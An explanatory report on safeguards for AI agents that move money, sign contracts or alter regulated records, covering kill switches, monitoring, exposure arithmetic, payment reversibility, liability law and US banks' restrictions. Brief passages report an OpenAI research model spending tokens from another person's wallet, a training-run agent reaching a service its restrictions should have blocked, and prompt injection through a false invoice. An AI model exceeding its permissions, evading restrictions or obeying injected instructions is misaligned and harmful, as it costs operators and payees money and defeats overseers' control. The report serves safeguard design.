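# Kill switches and continuous monitoring for AI agents that make payments, legal commitments and changes to regulated records

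## What makes an agent's action high-impact, and why one safeguard is not enough

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by calling software tools, with little or no human input at each step. An agent with access to a company's payment interface can pay an overdue invoice, rather than just explain it or draft a reply to the supplier as a chatbot could. Developers have published tools that let agents send cryptocurrency, place trades, send email and change who may open a company's files. Operators keep such agents in check by restricting or approving some actions beforehand, and by watching the agent while it runs, ready to use a kill switch. A kill switch is a mechanism outside the agent that removes its ability to take further actions, whatever the agent does.

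AI agents have only recently begun to use tools that change things more than tools that read or analyse. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 publicly available agent tools and estimated their use from downloads. Action tools, which alter something outside the agent, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. However, a download does not prove that anyone ran the tool, and most action tools do medium-stakes work such as editing files. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined actual tool calls and found that 0.8% of a sample of 998,481, or about 8,000, looked irreversible. It also found signs of a safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval, for 80% of all calls, but that figure doesn't show how many of the 8,000 had one. These numbers are rough because a Claude model classified the calls, which came only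 from Anthropic's own traffic.

### From a tool call to the commit point

An agent that pays a company's suppliers, for example, consists of a language model and the software around it, called the runtime. The runtime gives the model an invoice, the matching purchase order and a record of the steps so far. The model outputs a tool call, a short structured request that names the payment tool, the supplier's account and the sum, say £400. The runtime sends the request to the payment service with a credential, a digital key that proves the agent's right to use the service. The service accepts or refuses the request, and the runtime adds the response to what the model reads before the next call.

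Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, divide an agent's cycle into five stages (perceive, plan, act, reflect, learn) and place controls along it. These controls filter inputs, verify the plan, restrict tool calls by permission, check for anomalies afterwards and keep logs throughout. They warn that a minor early error can cascade into a high-impact action several steps later.

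The cycle includes a commit point, after which the agent's side can no longer withdraw an action on its own. *Cordon* (2026), which describes a transaction system for agents, similarly defines a commit as the point when an effect becomes durable or visible to outsiders and can no longer be rolled back automatically. A payment that the agent has only drafted has not reached this point, but one that the service has accepted usually has, although the exact moment of finality differs between payment systems.

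An action is in flight from the request until its outcome is final and known. During this period, the supplier-payments agent can pay the same invoice more than once. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and Yao, 2026) points out that a response can time out after the write has committed. The model then receives an error message about a payment that went through, and outputs the same call again. If the second response also times out, a third payment follows. Across a few hundred open invoices, such a loop can easily reach two wrong payments per second. The retry is a reasonable response to the error message. According to *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026), the runtime cannot determine in bounded time whether the payment took place unless the service offers an authoritative answer, such as a status check or a repeat request that returns the original result.

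### What sets these actions apart

An agent's action is high-impact if it is hard or impossible to undo and it moves money, binds someone legally, affects a person's care or access to services, or alters a regulated record (one that the law requires to be accurate). An agent can permanently delete its own scratch notes without approval, for example, because the deletion is irreversible but has none of these effects.

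*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) defines an effect as irreversible if the runtime cannot restore the earlier state without someone else's help. Sent emails and cryptocurrency transfers are irreversible by this definition. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for several agents that share the same systems, lists payments among the few operations that cannot be reversed at all. A refund is a compensating action, which offsets the payment without erasing it and may depend on the cooperation of whoever now holds the money. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) therefore gives a system two options for a payment: withhold it until the state it depends on is secure, or compensate for it afterwards.

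An agent's speed can turn a small mistake into a high-impact one. A clerk who misreads an invoice may pay it twice and has a good chance of noticing by the third time, but an agent can repeat the mistake hundreds of times before anyone checks. Stein adds that many agents run on the same underlying models, so a fault in a widely used model can appear in all the agents that use it at once.

Some actions also change what people owe one another. A draft contract has no force, but once the agent accepts it, the other company may have rights it can enforce in court, even if nobody at the agent's company read the terms. Other people then rely on what the agent did. Once a supplier has shipped the goods, or a patient has taken a drug prescribed from an altered chart, correcting the record does not undo the shipment or the dose.

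A company that connects an agent to its bank account chooses to risk its own money, but the agent can also harm patients, customers and payees who made no such choice and are badly placed to notice an error early. Even the operator may be slow to notice. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that a research model at OpenAI spent test tokens of little value from someone else's wallet in June 2026, and that the company discovered this three months later.

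### When one action does all the harm

In February 2026 Nik Pash, a developer at OpenAI, gave his own AI agent, Lobstar Wilde, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $50,000 and an account on X. Strangers created a token in the agent's name and sent its wallet 5% of the supply. The agent regularly bought a few hundred dollars' worth of this token and sent it to people who begged for money online. One of them asked for 4 SOL (the currency of the Solana network), about $320, to treat an uncle's tetanus. The agent bought roughly $320 worth of the token, then transferred every token in the wallet, about 52 million by Pash's count and 53 million according to SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed*.

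In *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*, the agent's builder Pash, who writes as pashpashpash, traced the error to a crashed session. The session crashed because the name of a tool call exceeded a 200-character limit, and the crash skipped the step that normally saves important facts to disk. Pash started a new session and told the agent to catch up from the old transcripts. From these the agent recovered the habit of giving tokens away, but not the fact that the wallet already held 52 million of them. It checked the balance only after making a purchase, and took the whole balance to be what it had just bought. Commentators had first suspected a misread number, and ITC.ua's *Криптовалютний ШІ-агент помилково подарував жебраку $442 000 замість $350 у токенах Lobstar* passed on one user's guess that the agent had mistaken millions of tokens for thousands. Pash is describing his own mistake,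 but his account deserves more weight because he had the agent's files and the people guessing on X did not. It is also an example of the cascade that Qi and colleagues describe.

How much the agent lost depends on which token price is used. ForkLog and ITC.ua valued the tokens at about $250,000 when they left the wallet. SolanaFloor gives about $441,000 for the same moment, though ITC.ua attributes almost the same figure to a later price, after the story had spread and attracted buyers. The recipient sold everything within about 15 minutes and got around $40,000, because such a large, quick sale drove the price down.

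The disagreement over the transfer's value hardly matters for the choice of safeguard. The transfer was 125 times what the beggar had asked for if it was worth $40,000, and nearly 800 times if it was worth $250,000. A crude rule that refused any gift above ten times the request would have stopped it in either case. Pash learned of the transfer when people began tagging him online, and a kill switch pressed one second after the commit point would have saved none of the tokens, since the agent had already sent them all.

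*Atomix* (2026) shows the same thing in a controlled experiment. The researchers interrupted a workflow that sent real messages. They used five kinds of interruption, including a tool failure, a timeout and a veto before the commit, and ran 100 trials of each. A design that let messages go and compensated for them later leaked messages under four of the five. Three designs that held each message until the checks had passed leaked none, though this excludes cases, counted separately, in which the outside provider committed before the software had recorded the call. When the researchers made the system misclassify effects, 60% leaked because the check was never triggered. A check beforehand therefore protects only against actions that somebody has already recognised as irreversible.

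### When harm accumulates

The looping supplier-payments agent fails differently. Each of its payments is for £400, to a real supplier, against a real invoice, and would pass any sensible rule about single payments. No single payment does much harm, but the total loss grows until somebody stops the agent.

Exposure is the loss an agent can cause between its first wrong action and the moment it can commit no more:

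exposure = actions per second × average amount × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop) + in-flight actions

The rate includes only wrong actions. Time to detect runs from the first wrong action to the alert, time to decide runs from the alert to the order to stop, and time to stop runs from that order until the agent can no longer act. The last term is the value of actions the agent requested before the stop that still go through afterward.

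Suppose the agent makes 2 wrong payments a second, each for £400. Monitoring takes 600 seconds to raise an alert, the person on duty takes 120 seconds to decide, and the stop takes another 60 seconds. In those 780 seconds, the agent makes 2 × 780 = 1,560 wrong payments, which total £624,000. Each queued payment that goes through after the stop adds another £400.

The loop costs £800 a second. Detection accounts for £480,000 of the total loss, the decision to stop for £96,000 and the stop itself for £48,000. An instant kill switch would still leave a loss of £576,000, so a company that spent its whole budget on the switch would prevent less than 8% of the loss in this example. Cutting detection from ten minutes to one would reduce the loss to £192,000, even with the same slow switch.

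Most of the delay can also come after a human starts reviewing. On 20 September 2026 an agent in a training run at OpenAI reached an outside service that its restrictions should have blocked. The Indian Express' *From Australia’s Medicare to US government websites* and Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* both reported that the monitoring system flagged this after about 15 minutes and that a human reviewer began work three minutes later. According to Mediafax, OpenAI stopped the run only after about two and a half hours. No payments were involved, but at £800 a second, two and a half hours would cost £7.2 million, most of it after the reviewer had started work.

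The formula is a simplification that assumes a steady rate and a typical amount, and it counts gross loss, before any money is recovered. For medical decisions or altered records, the number of people or entries affected must replace the sum of money. The formula does not help with a case like Lobstar Wilde. If the supplier-payments agent had sent the whole £624,000 in one payment, cutting the 780 seconds to zero would not have reduced the loss.

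### Which safeguard acts on what

A check before each action can stop a single ruinous one, but it may pass every step of a harmful loop, and nobody can carefully review 7,200 payments an hour. Monitoring and a kill switch can cut the loop short, but only after the first action, so an operator needs both these and the advance checks.

| Safeguard | How it works | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Mandate | A recorded, usually signed, statement of what an agent may do for someone, within what limits and until when | Harm from a single action; the average amount |
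| Cumulative limit | A ceiling on the total value or number of actions over a period, counted across all agents and retries that share it | Total exposure, however slow the response |
| Approval gate | A check that holds an action before its commit point until an authorised person decides | Harm from a single action |
| Continuous monitoring | Automatic checking of an agent's actions and their effects while it runs, with defined responses to what it finds | Time to detect; time to decide, where the response is fixed in advance |
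| Kill switch | Removal of the agent's power to commit, often through revocation, the withdrawal of a permission or credential that the agent already holds | Time to stop |
| Handling of work under way | Cancelling or tracing actions whose outcome is open, then compensating actions where they are possible | In-flight actions; the part of the loss that remains after recovery |

Every row depends on the safeguard itself working. If the service that counts payments towards the cumulative limit goes down, the agent can either keep paying without a count or refuse to pay. Refusing actions when a required check, log or control is unavailable is called failing closed. This is normally right for supplier payments, because a late payment does less damage than an uncontrolled one. A hospital may have to decide differently, because its safe state, the condition in which a stopped system does least harm,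 may include keeping some services running while the agent itself can no longer act.

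## Payments and account closures: what can be undone and who bears the loss

The looping supplier-payments agent sent £624,000 before anyone stopped it. How much the company can recover depends on the payment method, because each has its own commit point and recovery procedure. Who bears the remaining loss depends mostly on whether, in law, the payer authorised the payments.

### How final each payment method is

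Card payments are the easiest to contest. The card issuer approves a charge within seconds, but under Regulation Z, the US federal rule on consumer credit, the cardholder has 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to report a billing error in writing. The issuer must resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and within 90 days at most. The card networks also have their own dispute procedures, which commonly allow about 120 days. If the cardholder wins, the merchant usually pays. According to a law firm's alert on Mondaq, merchants with many disputes also risk penalties and may lose their card payment processor.

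Batch bank transfers can often be stopped before the commit point and sometimes reversed after it. In the United States, a company sends its bank a file of payments, which the bank forwards at set hours through the Automated Clearing House (ACH) network. Until then, the company can often withdraw the file, even hours after the agent prepared it. After settlement, the rules set by Nacha, which governs the network, give the sender five banking days to reverse a payment, but only for errors such as a duplicate, a wrong amount or a wrong recipient. The looping agent's duplicates would qualify. A reversal can still fail if the recipient has already spent the money. Separately, a consumer's bank can generally return an unauthorised ACH debit for 60 days.

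A wire transfer, which a bank sends individually and often for a large sum, is much harder to recover. Citibank's *Agreement for Online Funds Transfers* (2024) lets a customer cancel a wire only if the request gives the bank reasonable time to act before it executes the transfer. After that, the wire can be cancelled only if both Citibank and the recipient's bank voluntarily agree. The customer may get back less than the original sum, because the banks can deduct charges and Citibank converts foreign currency at the rate on the day of return.

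Those are one bank's terms, but they follow the pattern of Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), the state law on wires and commercial payment orders. Once the recipient's bank has accepted a payment, Article 4A allows cancellation mainly for unauthorised orders and for mistakes such as duplicates, overpayments and payments to the wrong person. Even then the recipient's bank generally has to agree.

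Consumers who send money abroad have a stronger right under US federal law, which Citibank restates in its terms. They can cancel within 30 minutes of authorising the payment. If this right had covered all the looping agent's payments, the company could have cancelled all of them, because the agent stopped only 13 minutes after making the first one. Businesses don't have this right, but a company can create the same delay by holding its agent's payments for 30 minutes before sending them to the bank.

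Instant transfers leave almost no time to stop a payment. FedNow and RTP in the United States and Faster Payments in Britain deliver money within seconds at any hour, and the sender cannot revoke a completed payment. The sender's bank can only ask for the money back. Under the Faster Payments recovery procedure, the sender's bank contacts the recipient's bank within two working days of the customer's report. If the money is still there and the recipient does not contest the claim, the customer should get it back within 20 working days.

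A confirmed cryptocurrency transfer has no such procedure, because there is no recipient's bank to ask. Only the person who controls the receiving wallet can send the tokens back, as Lobstar Wilde's owner discovered. Companies that issue dollar-backed tokens can sometimes freeze them at the recipient's address, but the payer usually has no right to demand this.

| Payment method | Usual commit point | What remains possible afterwards | Time limit |
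|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer credit card | The issuer approves the charge | A dispute, which the merchant may have to pay for | 60 days from the statement under Regulation Z; commonly about 120 days under network rules |
| ACH batch transfer | The bank sends the file | Reversal of duplicates and certain other errors | Five banking days after settlement |
| Wire | The bank executes the order | A recall that needs the recipient's bank to agree | No guaranteed period, except 30 minutes for consumer transfers abroad |
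| Instant transfer | The system accepts the payment, within seconds | A request for the money back | No right to cancel |
| Cryptocurrency | The network confirms the transfer | A voluntary return by the recipient | None |

How much the company can recover depends on the recipient as well as the payment method. The looping agent paid real suppliers. They have a reason to refund a customer they want to keep, or they can credit the extra money against the next invoice. If they returned 90% of the £624,000, the company would lose £62,400 plus the cost of tracing 1,560 payments. If the same money went to a fraudster by instant transfer, the company might recover nothing.

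### Who pays when the money does not come back

For consumers in the United States, the main protection is Regulation E, which covers electronic transfers from bank accounts. A consumer who reports a stolen card or password within two business days of discovering the theft bears at most $50 of the loss. After those two days the limit rises to $500, and there may be no limit for later transfers if the consumer does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days of the statement that shows it.

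These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. Regulation E does not count a transfer as unauthorised if the consumer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank that this person no longer had permission. This applies even if the person goes beyond the consumer's instructions. Someone who lends a relative a debit card to withdraw $50 therefore bears the loss if the relative takes $500. Mondaq applies the same reasoning to AI agents, so a customer who gives an agent a banking password to pay one bill may be responsible for other payments they never wanted.

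Regulation Z gives cardholders more protection. It limits their liability for unauthorised use to $50, but a charge counts as authorised if the person who made it had actual, implied or apparent authority. Apparent authority means that the cardholder made the person look authorised. Mondaq argues that charges made by an agent that exceeded its instructions could count as authorised under this standard. The cardholder can still dispute charges for goods that never arrived, that differed from what the seller promised or that the cardholder did not accept. Some buyers who merely regret an agent's choice may therefore claim that there was a problem with delivery, at the merchant's expense.

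Businesses have less protection. Under Article 4A, a company and its bank can agree on a security procedure, such as a password and a one-time code. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the company is generally liable for the payment even if nobody there authorised it. Citibank tells customers that its procedure checks whether a request has the right credentials but does not check its contents for errors. The supplier-payments agent used a valid credential every time, so its owner would have little claim against the bank for the 1,560 payments.

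### Why the bank needs to know that permission has ended

Switching off an agent does not notify the bank that the agent has lost its authority. The provider may still hold the password, or another copy may still be running. Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (May 2026) treats a human delegate's transactions as authorised, including those the customer "did not want or intend", until the customer has told the bank otherwise and the bank has had a reasonable opportunity to act.

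If the looping agent kept running for an hour while its bank acted on such a notice, it would send another £2.88 million at £800 a second. The National Law Review (2026) advises banks to prepare staff to take these calls, record the agent's name and provider, replace the customer's credentials and reset the devices that the bank recognises. A later section describes how to revoke an agent's credentials. The customer also needs a record of when the bank received the notice, because that time helps determine which transactions the customer must legally pay for.

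### Where the law remains unsettled

Mondaq's law-firm alert calls the dispute between customer and bank "largely settled" and says that people who share their credentials bear the consequences unless they had notified the bank or the bank breached its own security procedure. Others are less certain. According to The Paypers (2026), officials think the law may need to clarify how customers authorise autonomous systems and who is liable when something goes wrong. IBTimes UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts* distinguishes giving an agent access to an account from approving everything it does afterwards.

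The law firm's view is strongest when an agent misunderstands its user. Theft is a harder case. If a criminal steals a password that a customer gave to an AI company, the exclusion in Regulation E does not clearly apply, because the customer never gave the criminal access. Prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, is harder still. The agent might read a false invoice and pay the criminal with the customer's own credentials. The bank can argue that the customer's chosen agent made the payment, while the customer can reply that the criminal caused it and nobody authorised the criminal.

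The Electronic Fund Transfer Act, the law behind Regulation E, invalidates contract terms that waive the rights it gives consumers, so a bank cannot settle these cases simply by changing its terms. TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* reports that Citi's new terms leave customers at fault even if someone hacks their agent. If the hack leads to a transfer that the Act classes as unauthorised, the Act should override those terms. Business customers lack this protection because the Act covers only consumer accounts.

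Mondaq sees greater uncertainty in disputes between the user and the agent's provider. Its example is an agent that books a flight matching every stated preference but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The user could say that a usable connection was an obvious condition, and the provider could answer that nobody specified it. A court would have to examine what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. Visa has begun to require agent providers to verify the user's instruction, enforce its limits and keep records. A signed mandate can supply some of this evidence. Complying with Visa's requirements should protect a provider from network penalties, but the user can still sue the provider.

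### What the US banks did in late 2026

Several large US banks restricted outside agents in the weeks after Meta launched Muse, a personal AI assistant, in September 2026. JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors on 13 October that the bank would not let such agents act inside customer accounts. Customers can still share balances through services such as Plaid, which connects apps to bank accounts, but agents cannot use these connections to pay bills or move money. Under terms that the National Law Review dates to 1 January 2027, a customer who gives an agent access authorises everything the agent does.

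Bank of America is limiting agents' access to deposits while it works out who is liable for the payments they make. Its chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said on 14 October that a human should approve money leaving an account. The Paypers also reports that the bank is working with agent providers so customers do not lose track of money an agent has moved.

Charles Schwab, a brokerage and bank, said on 16 October that it was blocking unauthorised agents, including Muse. The National Law Review puts the number of blocked attempts at 10 to 20 a week, while PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports dozens. The difference may come from the chief executive's vague phrase, "tens and twenties". Schwab is developing connections that would let outside agents read balances and do research but not move money. As IBTimes UK explains, these connections will use the Model Context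 Protocol, an open standard for linking AI applications to other software, but whether access is read-only depends on the permissions Schwab sets, not on the protocol.

Citi also bars outside agents from logging in or transacting on its digital banking platforms, but allows limited read-only access through approved providers. In November it changed its online agreement to make customers responsible for what their agents do. TechRadar notes that this extra liability does not cover Citi's own AI tools.

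Wells Fargo chose to allow outside agents at the customer's risk. According to the National Law Review, its terms from 24 November treat all transactions by a customer's agent as authorised and disclaim any duty to monitor them. The bank's own summary, *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), is more cautious, saying that the bank "may" treat an agent's requests as the customer's own and that it can block particular tools.

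The PNC agreement described in WPXI's *PNC moves to bar third-party AI agents from transacting on customer accounts* (2026) has a later date, 19 December. It is meant to keep outside agents out of customer accounts, and TechRadar reports that the bank also refuses responsibility for agents that customers let in.

The banks acted on limited public evidence of harm. IBTimes UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* describes reports that some agents had contacted bank call centres or seemed to act independently of their users, but finds no proof of widespread unauthorised transfers or losses. Morgan Stanley also blocked outside agents, although a source familiar with the bank said it had not seen rogue agents in its systems.

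### Read-only access and the power to move money

An agent with read-only access can find an unpaid bill or compare savings rates, but it cannot pay the bill or move the savings. It can still expose private financial information or give wrong advice, but it cannot take a payment past its commit point on its own, because the customer has to act on the advice before any money moves.

When a customer shares their password with an agent, the bank has difficulty blocking the agent without also blocking the customer. The National Law Review points out that the agent looks identical to the customer in the bank's systems. It has all the customer's permissions, no limits of its own and no separate record of its actions. If the customer also passes on the one-time code, the second login check no longer shows that a human is present.

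A dedicated connection can give each agent its own permissions. David Sacks, a technology investor quoted in The Blaze's *Banks warn customers* (2026), wants banks to support agents that customers direct themselves. He cites American Express's connection to Muse, which lets users grant, limit and revoke access. Sacks accepts read-only access as an interim step, and he regards letting an agent transact with a customer's full credentials as a separate category of risk. His proposal addresses much of the banks' argument about security, because a bank could cancel one agent's access without changing the customer's password. It does not settle who pays when an agent makes a mistake within its permitted limits.

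US regulation has not settled the terms on which third parties can access bank account data. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) required banks to share this data with authorised third parties, free of charge, through dedicated interfaces. A federal court blocked enforcement, and the first compliance date, in April 2026, passed without effect. The CFPB sent a revised proposal for White House review in August. According to the National Law Review, the open questions include whether banks may charge for access and who can represent a customer.

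### The banks' interest in cheap deposits

Banks also have a financial reason to keep outside agents from moving money. The average US checking account pays about 0.1% interest, while alternatives pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 in checking earns about $10 a year and could earn $330 to $500 elsewhere. Many people never move the money because it takes effort, but an agent could move it automatically.

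The Paypers reports that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost the banks about $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. This is an extreme case, because customers would still keep some cash on hand for bills. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, also warns that losing these cheap deposits could affect lending, because banks use them to fund loans.

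The banks could have both security and commercial motives, and both fit most of what they have done. The password problem justifies blocking agents that log in as the customer, but it does not justify permanently refusing to offer a separate, limited permission to move money. According to PYMNTS, JPMorgan is building its own tool, Smart Cash, to move customers' spare money automatically, so it evidently does not object to automation itself. PNC treats the matter partly as competition, arguing in PYMNTS's *PNC Combats AI-Enabled Deposit Flight With Better Tech and Service* (2026) that banks must offer better services as technology makes deposits easier to move. If banks keep their restrictions after they have secure connections and clear liability rules, the commercial explanation will become more convincing.

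### When an agent closes an account

A bank can also let an agent review fraud alerts and close customers' accounts that look suspicious. If the agent closes an account wrongly, the bank normally pays out the balance, but the customer's wages may be returned to the employer, and rent and loan payments may fail. The customer may also have difficulty opening another account, because many US banks consult ChexSystems, a reporting agency that can keep a record of suspected account misuse for five years.

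An agent that wrongly closed one account every ten seconds would close 78 in the 780 seconds of the payments example. Even if the customers got their full balances back, they might be unable to pay their rent while the accounts were closed. Reopening the accounts would not undo an eviction notice or a late-payment record.

A temporary freeze is easier to reverse than a closure. It keeps the account number, payment instructions and history in place, so staff can restore service without asking the customer to start again. But the customer may be unable to buy food while the freeze lasts. In December 2022 the CFPB found that Wells Fargo had frozen more than a million accounts over several years because of a faulty automated fraud filter. Customers lost access to their money for at least two weeks on average, and the CFPB said the bank could have used less harmful measures.

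A narrower freeze does less damage. The bank can block transfers to new recipients while wages still arrive and established bills go out. It can also hold one suspicious payment and leave the account open. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay an outgoing payment by up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to investigate. For a fraud-review agent, a short hold that expires unless a human extends it is a safer default than the power to close accounts.

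In Britain, for contracts made from 28 April 2026, a bank that ends an open-ended payment-account contract must generally give 90 days' notice, up from two months, and a sufficiently specific reason. Customers can use that time to complain or to move their wages and bills elsewhere. Exceptions include cases where the bank reasonably suspects serious crime or where other law requires it to close the account. Money-laundering law can also prevent a bank from explaining its suspicion. If a fraud-review agent wrongly flags a customer, that customer may therefore get neither the 90 days' notice nor an explanation.

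The United States has no general federal notice period for closing deposit accounts. Contracts often let the bank decide how much notice to give, and some do the same for online access. Wells Fargo, for instance, can end a customer's online access at any time and has no duty to restore it. The bank will try to give notice but does not promise it.

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Closing someone's only bank account would very likely qualify. The article allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards. The GDPR's recitals, which guide its interpretation, give fraud monitoring as an example of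 what such a law may cover. A bank relying on this last exception therefore needs a law that authorises the automated decision, and suspicion of a crime is not enough by itself. Britain has since replaced Article 22 with a version that allows most automated decisions but still entitles people to challenge them and obtain human intervention.

An account closure may still fall under Article 22 even if an employee clicks "approve". In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company's automated credit score was itself an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it when refusing a loan. By the same reasoning, a bank whose staff routinely accept an agent's recommendations to close accounts may still be making automated decisions.

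## Contracts and other legal commitments made by agents

Unlike a wrong payment, which spends money a company already has, a wrong contract creates a new debt. An agent can commit a company by placing an order, accepting a supplier's terms or promising a customer a discount. Stopping the agent does not cancel these commitments, and some can take effect after the stop.

### How software binds the company that uses it

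A contract normally requires one side to make an offer, the other to accept it, and both to intend to be bound. Because a program has no intentions, it was once doubtful whether software could form a contract. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which drafts model statutes for US states, addressed this in the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA. According to the law firm Proskauer, the District of Columbia and every state except New York have adopted it.

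Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no individual knew what they did or reviewed the terms. For example, if a carmaker's computer orders parts and the supplier's computer confirms the order, the two companies have a contract. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. The official comments explain that the necessary intention comes from programming and using the machine, and they treat the software as a tool whose user is generally responsible for its results. The drafters also foresaw programs that learn and rewrite their own instructions, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition of "electronic agent".

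The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024, but it has no force until a country enacts it. Article 5 prevents a court from rejecting a contract solely because no human reviewed it. Under Article 7, the parties can agree on a procedure for attributing an automated action. Without one, the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. UNCITRAL (2025) explains in its guide to the law that courts may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. These factors matter when a company uses an agent that another firm runs. Article 7 covers only attribution, so what that person owes depends on other law.

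### Decisions on who answers for the software

The best-known decision is *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel after his grandmother's death and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website ruled out claims after travel. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate, and that Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. It awarded him C$812, including interest and fees, for negligent misrepresentation. Because the award compensated him for relying on a false statement, the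 tribunal did not have to decide whether the chatbot had made a contract.

Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm reached a similar result under unfair-competition law. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes the case of a clinic whose chatbot falsely called its two doctors specialists in aesthetic medicine or plastic surgery. The court rejected the argument that the chatbot was a third party and prohibited the false claims, but allowed an appeal. California ruled out a related defence in 2025 with AB 316, which prevents defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

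A Chinese court, by contrast, held that a chatbot's promise to pay a user 100,000 yuan if its information proved wrong was not a binding offer, because AI cannot make legally recognised expressions of intent. City News Service reports that the user sued the developer for 9,999 yuan and lost at first instance. Taken literally, the court's reasoning would also undermine ordinary automated sales, which China's e-commerce law recognises. The result is easier to defend on the narrower ground that the developer had done nothing to suggest its chatbot could promise compensation.

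On 4 August 2026, in *Amazon v Perplexity*, a US federal appeals court lifted an order barring Perplexity's shopping agent from Amazon's site (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). The court reasoned that, under computer-access law, the user who gave the agent its task had accessed Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not. The case did not concern contract formation, and Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that retailers can still try to enforce their terms of service. But the court's reasoning, like UETA, points towards treating an agent's actions as the user's.

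### When the agent makes a mistake

A company can sometimes escape a contract that its agent made by mistake, but it has fewer rights than a person who makes a mistake when dealing with an agent. Under section 10 of UETA, a customer who types 1,000 instead of 100 can avoid the order if the seller's software gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The customer must report the error promptly, follow the seller's reasonable instructions for returning the goods and have gained no benefit from them. A confirmation screen normally removes this right because it gives the customer enough chance to correct the error.

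If a company's own agent orders 1,000 units instead of 100, the company does not have this right. It can still avoid the order if it had agreed with the supplier on a procedure for detecting errors, the company followed the procedure, and the supplier missed the error because it did not. Without such an agreement, the ordinary law of mistake applies, which mainly helps when the supplier knew or should have known of the error.

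*Quoine v B2C2*, decided by Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020, shows how hard this can be to prove. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it through an automated program. In April 2017 a fault at Quoine left the exchange with almost no current orders. B2C2's program then sold ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. Its programmer had set this fallback price for when the program lacked market data. The buyers were other customers, whose holdings Quoine's software was selling off automatically. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, although its terms said that completed orders were irreversible.

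B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won. Quoine argued that the trades were void because the buyers had made a mistake, but this defence would succeed only if B2C2 had known of the mistake. Because the programs did only what their code determined, the majority considered what the programmer knew between writing the program and the trades taking place. It found that he had not thought the program would trade at this price only if there was a mistake. In dissent, Jonathan Mance asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and concluded that such a trader would have seen an obvious error.

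The majority's test is harder to apply to an agent built on a language model, because no programmer chooses the price it offers. UNCITRAL considered a rule that would infer the user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which the user deployed it, but left the question to judges. Its Model Law instead includes an optional rule, Article 8. Unless the parties agree otherwise, the other party cannot rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that the user did not. This is closer to Mance's approach than to the majority's. The rule could protect a company whose agent ordered 20,000 pumps from a supplier that normally sold it 200. An order for 250 would probably stand, because the supplier would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

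### Actual and apparent authority

An agent can also do something that its user never allowed or no longer allows. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third)* (2006), an influential summary of US law, distinguishes two kinds of authority for human representatives. Actual authority depends on what the principal, the person or company being represented, has told the representative. Apparent authority, which also matters for card charges, depends on what the other side reasonably believes, provided that the belief can be traced to the principal's words or conduct.

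Suppose a company tells its buyer to spend no more than £10,000 on any order, but the buyer orders £15,000 of goods. The buyer has no actual authority for this order. If the supplier doesn't know about the limit and the company has presented the buyer as its purchasing manager, the company is probably still bound, because the buyer has apparent authority.

The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *4.6 Apparent Agency* requires that the principal caused the other side to believe the representative had authority, and that the other side reasonably relied on that belief to its detriment. An AI agent's own statement that it may sign contracts therefore proves nothing by itself. It is much better evidence if the company introduced the agent to a supplier and paid the supplier's first ten invoices.

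Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* describes a harder case, known only from a social media post. A customer spent an hour persuading a small British company's chatbot to grant an 80% discount, and the company cancelled the resulting order. The company had put the chatbot on its site and the chatbot issued a discount code, which supports the customer's side. But a customer who needs an hour to get 80% off has good reason to doubt that the company approved it.

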